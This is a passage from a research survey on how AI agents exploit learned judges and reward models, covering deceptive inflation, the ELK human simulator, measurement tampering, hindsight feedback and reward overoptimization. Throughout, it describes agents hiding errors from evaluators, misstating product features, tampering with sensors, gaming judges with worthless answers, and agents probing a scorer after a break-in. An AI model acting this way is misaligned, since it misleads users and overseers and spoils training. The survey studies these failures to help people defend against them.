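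One commenter found the essay's claim about closeness magical. Suppose a police department trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. It would be strange to oppose this because the model is close to one that plans perfect crimes. The objection is fair to the claim as the essay states it, because a predictor needs goals and a search over actions before it can manipulate anyone. A reward model has neither, but training supplies both when it optimizes an agent against the reward model's scores.

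Garrabrant later gave a more precise version in a conversation with Rohin Shah, which Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By closeness he mainly meant that an overseer would struggle to tell the two apart. He thought that, with enough work, people might learn to tell whether a very capable system is thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system models people to help them or to manipulate them. He therefore wanted researchers to explore systems that never think about people and work only on subjects such as physics.

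Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot when the task already involves modelling people, but he was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much a system learns about people depends much more on its task than on who supplies the feedback. If people train a system to do physics, it will learn mostly physics, while a system that sells things will learn about customers whoever trains it. He also doubted that avoiding human models would stay safe as systems improve. A physics system only somewhat smarter than people would know too little about them to deceive them, but a far more capable one that sought more resources would have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly.

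On this view, a travel company gains little by removing models of humans from its booking assistant, because the assistant has to understand customers to be useful. A company that wants better batteries has more of a choice, because it can score designs with a physical simulation or a laboratory test and then ask engineers who played no part in the scoring to review the winning design.

During the conversation, Shah accepted Garrabrant's point that judging a system's results can require little information about people, but judging how it reached them conveys much more about how people think. He guessed that feedback on the process might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a number he said he had made up, and in a marketing system by only about 1%. This is a drawback of MONA and other methods in which an overseer approves each step, because the agent learns in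 detail what the overseer finds convincing.

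## When the agent supplies the evidence the judge sees

An agent that cannot influence its judge may still control what the judge reads. Freezing a model of the booking customer, or decoupling its approval, doesn't help if the model sees only the chat and treats the assistant's false report of a booking as true. The model applies the right standard, because it correctly predicts that a ticket would please the customer. Its only error, which the customer shares, is about whether there is a ticket.

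### The delusion box

Researchers call the extreme case a delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent choose what its own sensors show. An agent rewarded for camera images of bridges could enter the box and see only bridges. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a simpler trick, in which an agent that has learned to recognize bridge-building plays a video of it to its own camera.

Scoring plans by present standards removes the incentive to brainwash a judge, but not the incentive to show the judge misleading images. The agent's present classifier already labels such images as successes, so a plan to produce them scores well without any change to the classifier. Developers can add counterexamples labeled as failures, such as a television standing in front of the camera. But they can't anticipate every trick, and the classifier will miss more of them if the agent keeps learning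 while the classifier stays fixed.

Demski divides this problem, like wireheading, into an easy and a hard version. To solve the easy version, designers apply the classifier to the agent's model of the world instead of its camera images. A plan to play the video then scores badly, because the agent's model predicts that no bridge will get built. The hard version arises because nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the world. Some situations will fool the model too, and Demski leaves open how to guarantee that an agent avoids them.

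A modelled judge outside the agent usually can't use even the easy solution. A reward model reads the agent's reply, not its picture of the world, so the judge is in the same position as the camera. The agent's network may accurately represent that the booking failed while the judge has no access to that representation.

### What feedback on partial evidence rewards

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when an agent trains on the verdicts of an evaluator who sees only part of what it did. Let G be the true total reward of a sequence of events, and let G_obs be the total the evaluator expects after seeing the available evidence. These correspond to the earlier V and H. The evaluator overestimates by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates by max(0, G − G_obs).

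The researchers define two kinds of bad behavior relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the evaluator's average overestimation and looks better to the evaluator.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the evaluator's average underestimation, but its true value is lower.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the whole hour on last week's work makes a more complete impression, but the student gets less done.

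Their worked example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a toolkit that runs on top of the drivers. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts one more point for the user.

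Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the agent stopped (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5), and so values the log at −2. An agent that hides its errors therefore appears to earn 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, but it really earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. An agent that reports its errors earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the evaluator estimates this correctly.

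The table adds a case in which the attempt succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% success | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
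| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the agent has even odds of success, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, so training on the evaluator's verdicts selects for hiding them, which is called deceptive inflation. When the odds are poor and the evaluator is suspicious, the agent should stop, but an honest stop produces the same log as a hidden failure. The agent instead makes the attempt with its errors visible, losing 3.5 points to show that it isn't hiding a failure, which is called overjustification.

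Making the evaluator more suspicious therefore does not reliably fix the problem by itself. In this example, hiding errors no longer scores better than logging them once the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that silence means concealment, but a suspicious evaluator also penalizes agents that had a good reason to be silent. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the same events always produce the same evidence. If a truly optimal policy doesn't look best to the evaluator, any suboptimal policy that does look best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the optimal policy.

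The proof assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, so the agent can hide an error but can't make claims about it. The paper mentions, but sets aside, the case of an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. The booking assistant can also make such claims, which gives it more room to mislead.

### Two ways to improve the model of the person

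A reward model that copied the software evaluator exactly would still assign 4.5 to hidden errors and 3.5 to logged ones, because it inherits the whole mistake from the evaluator.

A more promising approach models the evaluator's beliefs as well as their choices. A developer who knows that the evaluator took a silent log to mean "probably stopped" can infer the evaluator's preferences from their choices, then train the agent on those preferences. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases, giving the learner the evaluator's exact beliefs. Standard training chose a bad policy in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three.

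The corrected learner failed in the software example with even odds, where it still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's comparisons show only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a success with errors suppressed could be worth 100 points and an ordinary success −80, and the comparisons would be the same as if both were worth 10. More comparisons can't separate these possibilities, because the evaluator can't tell the two kinds of success apart.

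The correction also needs the person's beliefs as an input. When no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. But beliefs vary between people, and Lang and colleagues point out that nobody forms beliefs about everything in a complicated environment. They suggest modelling only what people expect about the things they care about.

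### The human simulator

Another possibility is to get the missing facts from the AI system itself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They imagine a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor network uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage will look good to them.

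Some action sequences replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, so the diamond still looks safe in the footage. But to predict what the camera shows after the tampering, the predictor's calculations have to represent the tampering in some way. So the developers add a reporter, another part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer.

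Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of events into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two agree wherever people can tell what happened. If the diamond is gone but the camera is showing a recording of it, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

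The human simulator has no modelling error, so by the usual measure it is an excellent modelled judge. Training may even favor it over the truthful reporter, because when the people who supply the answers make a mistake, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better.

Christiano and colleagues then try to find training data that would tell the two apart. Their first proposal has a trusted person operate the vault, invent tampering that would fool other people, and record what really happened. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer. It doesn't catch one that imitates an observer who checks for each of the hundred camera weaknesses the operator might have thought of, so the proposal fails when the vault's AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

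Next they suppose that trustworthy AI assistants teach people more science, so that people can label more complicated cases. Training could then yield a reporter that imitates the best-informed person this teaching can produce. Training a network on prediction might still discover things more efficiently than any process people can follow, and the reporter would again leave those out. Finally, people might adopt whichever model of the world best predicts the footage. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people couldn't use it to answer the question.

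In each case, improving the people only improves the person the reporter imitates. These worst-case arguments show that a method could produce the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it usually would. They find it plausible at first sight that a network would learn to translate, since the predictor has already figured out what happened.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the grounds that a human simulator responds only to the footage. But a reporter could vary its answers without making them truer by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

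### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this problem on language models in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four datasets in which each text has several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted part of each dataset, the measurements are always right. In the rest, the measurements are sometimes all "yes" even though the outcome did not occur. A detection method has to separate real successes from faked ones using the texts and measurements, without the true answers for the untrusted part.

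One collection is a programming version of the vault. A short Python program puts a diamond in a list, and lines written for a "protector" and a "robber" then act on it. Three checks test whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as one, and a printed description that includes the word "Diamond". In one faked success, the protector rewrites the vault so that it always reports full shine and prints the word, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves a rock of equal hardness.

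The other collections use stories, programs and edited texts. GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target, and in some the AI forges the bank's website before the auditor looks. The programs come with test cases that a wrong program can pass. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first passes tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

The researchers' most successful approach on the stories and edited texts relies on incomplete tampering. When an agent tampers with only two of three checks, the checks disagree. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal representations to recognize such disagreements, then applied it to cases where every check agreed. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a real success above a faked one, so guessing would score 50%.

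On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a model trained on the true answers. On the stories, the classifier for disagreements did best but was still far worse than a model trained on the true answers, and some simple methods tended to rank faked successes above real ones. The classifier also beat the baselines on the edited texts. On the programs with test cases, which resemble a problem developers already have, the elaborate methods did worse than the simple ones.

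The researchers constructed the faked successes themselves, so no agent in these experiments was trying to escape detection, as an agent learned to do in Uesato and colleagues' block experiment. The programs with test cases and the edited texts also contain no botched attempts that leave strong evidence, though a real agent might leave plenty of it.

### More evidence, and evidence from elsewhere

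Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to show the judge more, either with many cameras that watch one another or with evaluators who pay much closer attention. They decline to rely on either measure because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat all the sensors, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

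The Python vault shows why the number of checks matters less than where they get their information. All three checks query the same vault object, which the program can rewrite, so a fourth check of the same kind would add little. It would be much more useful to keep a record of the diamond where neither the protector nor the robber can reach it.

The same distinction applies to the booking assistant's tool log, which is independent evidence only if the assistant can't suppress errors. The software agent in Lang and colleagues' example could suppress them, so its log was partly its own account. The airline's reservation system would be better evidence, because the assistant can change it only by making a booking.

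Such evidence is often hard to get. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few complete observations, which take a lot of effort to collect, with many partial ones that take little. Developers can use spot checks of this kind to measure how often the judge is wrong and to correct its training. When nobody can inspect a plan's effects, as with the vault's most complicated action sequences, the developer can only ask the AI, which again requires the AI to report truthfully.

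### Judging after the consequences

People also judge on partial evidence because they judge too early. A shopper who rates a chat before the parcel arrives is rating a prediction that the assistant helped to form. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing the judge what happened next. After the conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The judge compares the service with another shop's only after seeing that outcome.

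The experiments used chatbots for shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot sees the features of three products and the customer doesn't. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and the judge and predicted the outcomes.

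The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, with reinforcement learning. With immediate feedback, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of customers' purchases fell to −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With simulated hindsight the rating was only 0.41, but the true value rose to 0.18.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot at the end of the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone also gave another rating.

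| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, so a perfect model of those ratings would not have helped choose between them. Their first ratings were also unrelated to the true value of their decisions when they had used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but significantly correlated with it when they had used the other chatbot.

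This is good evidence that training on simulated outcomes can help real people in a narrow task. Participants chose from a few set questions and received answers that the researchers had generated in advance, and each purchase had one clear test of success. The researchers also compared the simulated judge with people in ten scenarios. Its preferred shop always matched the majority choice of 30 participants, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios are too few to find the rare disagreements that an agent would exploit.

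### Who predicts the consequences

Liang and colleagues argue that the agent has no incentive to distort the predicted outcomes, even if the predictor is inaccurate. The predictor doesn't read the conversation, so nothing the chatbot writes can change the prediction for a given purchase. They tested a weak predictor by replacing the much larger model with the chatbot's own underlying model. The true value of purchases after reinforcement learning was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger predictor and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

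The argument depends on the predictor not seeing the conversation, because the agent in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' loan experiment learned to influence a frozen model that read its text. Developers would also have to avoid training the predictor on the satisfaction ratings, because optimistic predictions would get good ratings.

Even with these precautions, the chatbot affects which purchase the predictor has to assess. Suppose the predictor wrongly assumes that every television above $1,500 has 8K resolution. A chatbot that steers customers toward expensive sets then gets good ratings for sets that lack 8K. It benefits from the predictor's mistake without having influenced the predictor. With only three products to choose from, such mistakes can do little harm, but a wider search would find more of them.

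The simulated outcome may also leave out important information. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the simulated outcome showed no problem, although the purchase was worth 0.81 instead of 1 on the researchers' measure. Their fuller version, in which the judge learns about all the products, would expose this omission. In the version used in the study with people, non-buyers also received no information. A chatbot trained that way could talk customers out of good purchases without being corrected, much as Williams and colleagues' filtered assistant steered customers away from trips.

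Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of consequences, the error from ignoring later ones is at most γ^(N+1) × d/(1 − γ). Here d is the range of possible rewards at each step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With d = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit falls from 9 at N = 0 to about 1.1 at N = 20 and 0.05 at N = 50. The proof doesn't cover errors in predicting the first N steps. It also assumes that the consequences reveal the truth when they arrive. This is true of a television's resolution, which the buyer sees on turning it on, but a good fake diamond can sit in a vault for years without being detected.

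## How much optimization a modelled judge withstands

A language model can write a practically unlimited number of replies, unlike a shopping chatbot with three products to recommend. Training can move the model a long way toward replies its judge overrates, so the harm from a judge's errors depends on how hard the agent optimizes against it.

### The gold-model experiments

Gao and colleagues measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of a human judge, because collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive. In each of 100,000 pairs of replies, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model. In the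 earlier notation, the gold score is H and the small model's score is M.

As optimization continued, M kept rising, while H rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed one of two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the judge's errors reduce that gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using runs of up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted a run with 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be exact near the start because its slope there is infinite.

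Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |

KL divergence is d squared, so best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence at which quality peaks, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. Best-of-n is hard to push that far. If quality peaked at 3 nats, which takes about 54 replies, an agent would need about 440,000 replies to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these experiments its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. It also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, so a distance that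 is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while b fell smoothly. Because b appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak's location, a small drop in b moves the peak a long way. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79.

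More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones changed nothing.

Gao and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard of subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL distance, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

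Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple noise, as in the earlier bell-curve examples, would not cause the gold score to fall.

The same pattern appears when developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

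### How far a given amount of data goes

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 replies. The highest gold score they reached grew very slowly with M, roughly as the square root of log M.

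They also prove an upper limit on the gain for a simplified case in which the quality of each reply is an independent draw from a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't help. A thousand times as many comparisons therefore raise that limit by only about 6.9 nats.

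In this theory, too much optimization is wasted but does no harm. An ideal reward model gives an average score to any reply the data give no information about, so optimization doesn't push the agent toward such replies. Real reward models give some of them high scores, which fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of the decline.

The square-root rule held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. However, all the labels came from the gold model, and plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

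### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model is right by definition, so these experiments contain no inherited error. They measure how far the small model departs from the judge it copies, but can't detect the judge's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues point this out, and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, which satisfied the people rating it.

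The gold model's standards also never change, and its labels were perfectly consistent, unlike those of a group of people. Gao and colleagues built the gold and small models on the same architecture, so the two may share blind spots. A reply that fools both counts as good, so the curves could understate the damage. The agents were also too weak to try to deceive a reward model, and the researchers warn that their curves may not hold for agents that can.

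In a smaller experiment, *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the next thing a person would say in an everyday conversation. An untrained copy of the model judged each prediction by comparing it with what the person had said. The judge's scores rose steadily, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the trained model reasoned before replying. Two annotators also compared the model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's reply 36.5% of the time before training and never afterwards. The replies had become wordy and full of needless affirmations.

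The agent scored well without matching the right answer, even though this judge was given that answer. Models trained without a judge, to assign high probability to people's actual words, won 47% to 50% of the comparisons. That favors imitation for this task, though the study used only two annotators and 100 conversations.

### One reply in 1,000

A judge can be accurate on nearly every reply and still fail under optimization. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agent's replies wrongly gets the judge's top score. The chance that best-of-n picks such a reply is 1 − 0.999^n.

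| Replies drawn | Chance of picking the exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 8.2 |

A developer who tests the judge on 100 ordinary replies has a 90% chance of never seeing the exploit.

Reinforcement learning can make the exploit the agent's standard reply. If the starting policy uses the exploit in one of every 1,000 replies, a policy that always uses it has a KL divergence of only log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. A policy that uses it in a tenth of its replies has a divergence of 0.37 nats, so a KL limit that allows useful learning also allows this.

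The agent has to stumble on the exploit before training can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how long that takes in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using LLM judges that grade answers to math problems. Some of these judges accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". They multiplied how often the agent produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the agent began to exploit the judge, it started with the answer that had the highest product. The answer the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

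Before any training, the base model gave one of the 14 known kinds of worthless answer only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Without intervention, it did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps, so the researchers mixed worthless answers into its earlier training to make them more common.

In their main runs, the judge had rewarded an exploit between 234 and 804 times by the time it took hold. Each training step used 256 answers, so the one-in-1,000 exploit would at first come up about once every four steps. At that rate, the judge would reward it only about 77 times in a 300-step run. It would probably go unnoticed in a run of that length and take over in one ten times as long.

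Task difficulty also mattered, since agents exploited their judges only on hard problems, which the starting model seldom solved. The training method compares eight answers to each problem, and when the honest ones fail, a fake that the judge accepts may be the only answer that earns a reward. On easy problems, correct answers also score well, so a fake has less of an advantage.

Developers can run this check before training. It covers only the flaws they already know to look for, and it predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, another worthless answer later replaced the first, and the judge accepted the new one even more often.

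### Errors with heavy tails

The exploit above gets the top score on a bounded scale. If scores have no upper limit, exploits can be rarer and more damaging, as in Turner and Baker's example, where the judge scores one plan in a million at 10 million. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a limit on KL divergence protects against such errors.

How much optimization a modelled judge withstands depends on how quickly its extreme errors become rarer. Its errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger. For example, suppose the model overrates a reply by at least t points with probability 1/t². It then overrates one reply in a million by 1,000 points or more. A policy that gives such a reply 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting policy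 of only about 0.08 nats. If it instead gives a reply overrated by a million points once in every 100,000 replies, it gains the same 10 points with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats. Almost all its replies are the same as before, so it is no more useful.

Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, with heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, loosening the KL penalty instead improves true quality without limit. They acknowledge that errors probably are related to quality in practice, which weakens this second result.

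Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, scored tens of thousands of random or ordinary texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for texts that the larger model would score unusually high found none more than about 2 points above average. The agent's starting policy was so unlikely to write the best one that an agent writing it 1% of the time would diverge from that policy by 13 nats. These tests don't rule out a rare reply with an enormous score, but they found no sign of one.

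Capping the score is a simple defense, and an LLM judge that grades from 0 to 10 already has a cap. The cap prevents an agent from earning a high average with almost no change in its behavior, but it does not affect the one-in-1,000 exploit, which only has to earn the top mark.

### Weak judges and strong agents

Many people expect a modelled judge to fail when the agent becomes more capable than the judge. This could happen because the judge is weak or because the capability gap is wide, and which cause applies matters to a developer deciding whether last year's judge can train this year's model.

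*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) paired two small agents with judges of several sizes. The agents solved grade-school math problems, and the judges said whether each solution looked right without seeing the correct answer. The table shows results for the agent with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps against three judges from the same family. The second column gives each judge's chance, before training, of scoring a right answer above a wrong one, where 50% is guessing.

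| Judge's parameters | Judge's skill | Agent's correct answers, before and after | Answers the judge accepts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 33%, then 9% | 68%, then 100% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 33%, then 25% | 57%, then 91% |
| 7 billion | 89% | 33%, then 33% | 47%, then 58% |

Better judges were harder for the agent to fool. Even the largest judge did not help this agent solve more problems, but neither did rewarding it for correct answers, so the fair comparison is with the 9% and 25%.

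The fooled judges mostly accepted fluent solutions with a mistake. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The agent got every earlier step right but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

To test the gap between judge and agent separately, Wang compared the smaller agent, trained against the 3-billion judge, with an agent three times its size, trained against the 7-billion judge. The 3-billion judge had the larger advantage over its agent, so it should have lasted at least as long if the gap decided the outcome. Its agent reached Wang's main threshold for fooling the judge after about 26 steps, while the larger agent took about 90. When they reached a slightly lower threshold, the smaller agent had moved 5 to 7 nats from its starting policy and the larger one about 14 to 16. Moving 5 to 7 nats is about enough to always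 use an exploit that the starting policy used one time in 1,000.

This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead over the agent, but with only 12 pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two. The only judge smaller than its agent fared no worse than a larger judge of similar skill, but the agent fooled both almost completely, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

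Other results also don't show that a stronger agent by itself makes over-optimization worse. Gao and colleagues found that the gold scores of agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between the modelled and gold scores. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests, and found that the gap tended to be smaller for more capable agents. Weak and strong agents alike nearly always passed the visible tests, but the strong ones more often wrote programs that worked. However, the judges in *SpecBench* were test suites, and even the strongest agents scored somewhat lower on the hidden tests.

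Whether a judge reasons before grading can matter as much as its size. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reason first with small judges that don't, and checked the results with a model of 120 billion parameters. Agents trained against the judges that don't reason learned to exploit them, earning high scores from them but doing badly with the large model. Agents trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved according to the large model, and much of that improvement came suddenly, after 700 to 1,000 training steps. Comparing two models' grades can't show whether these agents learned to write better replies or found a style that appeals to both judges.

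Clear instructions can also make up for a judge's smaller size. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters that graded replies against a detailed list of criteria was about as useful for training as one with 235 billion. Another approach is to have the agent help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a small frozen judge picks the winner of an argument between two copies of a stronger model. The paper tracks how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers during training, and reports less exploitation with debate than without it.

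### Good averages and bad choices

Developers often check a judge by measuring how well its scores agree with reference scores over a large collection of replies. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this can mislead. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But choosing the reply it scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved. GPT-5 found the best reply 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

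Most of the agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get poor replies from every model, and GPT-5 identified those prompts, but that doesn't help anyone choose between four replies to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the comparisons between similar replies ended in a tie.

Asking GPT-5 which of two replies was better worked much more reliably than comparing separate scores. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of the pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates both figures. The benefit was also less consistent in a stricter test with four replies.

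Optimization against Landesberg's judge is wasted but doesn't exploit it, since choosing at random between tied replies does no harm. It would still be a poor judge to train against, because when it scores good replies the same, a small error in a bad reply's favor is enough to make that reply win.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and robustness. One judge agreed with the correct grades 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers made it from. On hard problems, agents learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

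### Replacing the judge during training

A developer can also stop before the peak, collect new comparisons on the agent's current replies, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, then splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds gives

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

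The added gain is b·d·log k. By the same calculation as before, both the distance at the peak and the gain there are k times as large as with a single reward model. Ten rounds would then give ten times the peak gain of a single reward model. That growth can't continue for long, and Gao and colleagues say that the formula, which they did not test, must fail beyond some number of rounds. Retraining also does not change the losses from ordinary noise, which they associate with a.

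Collecting new comparisons from people also doesn't remove the errors the judge inherited, and it again allows the agent to influence the judge through its annotators. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes another danger, that the agent and judge adapt to each other until they have the same blind spots.

None of these measurements covers an agent that attacks its judge's software. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that had broken into an outside company during a security test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

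## Agents trained on simulated people and tested on real ones

Few of the experiments so far tested the trained agent on people. Researchers usually checked its work with a stronger model or an answer key, which can show that the agent exploited its judge but not how people would respond to the result. Several studies from 2026 come closer to real use. Most of them examine user simulators, which can be wrong about what a person would say next as well as about how that person would rate a reply.

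### One assistant, four simulated users, 283 people

Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small, 3-billion-parameter assistant against different simulated users and kept everything else the same. They built all the simulated users from a single 14-billion-parameter model. In the basic version, that model plays a user by following written instructions. A second version opens each conversation with a message from a real WildChat user. A third also adopts a randomly drawn personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the fourth, the researchers fine-tuned the model on real users' messages.

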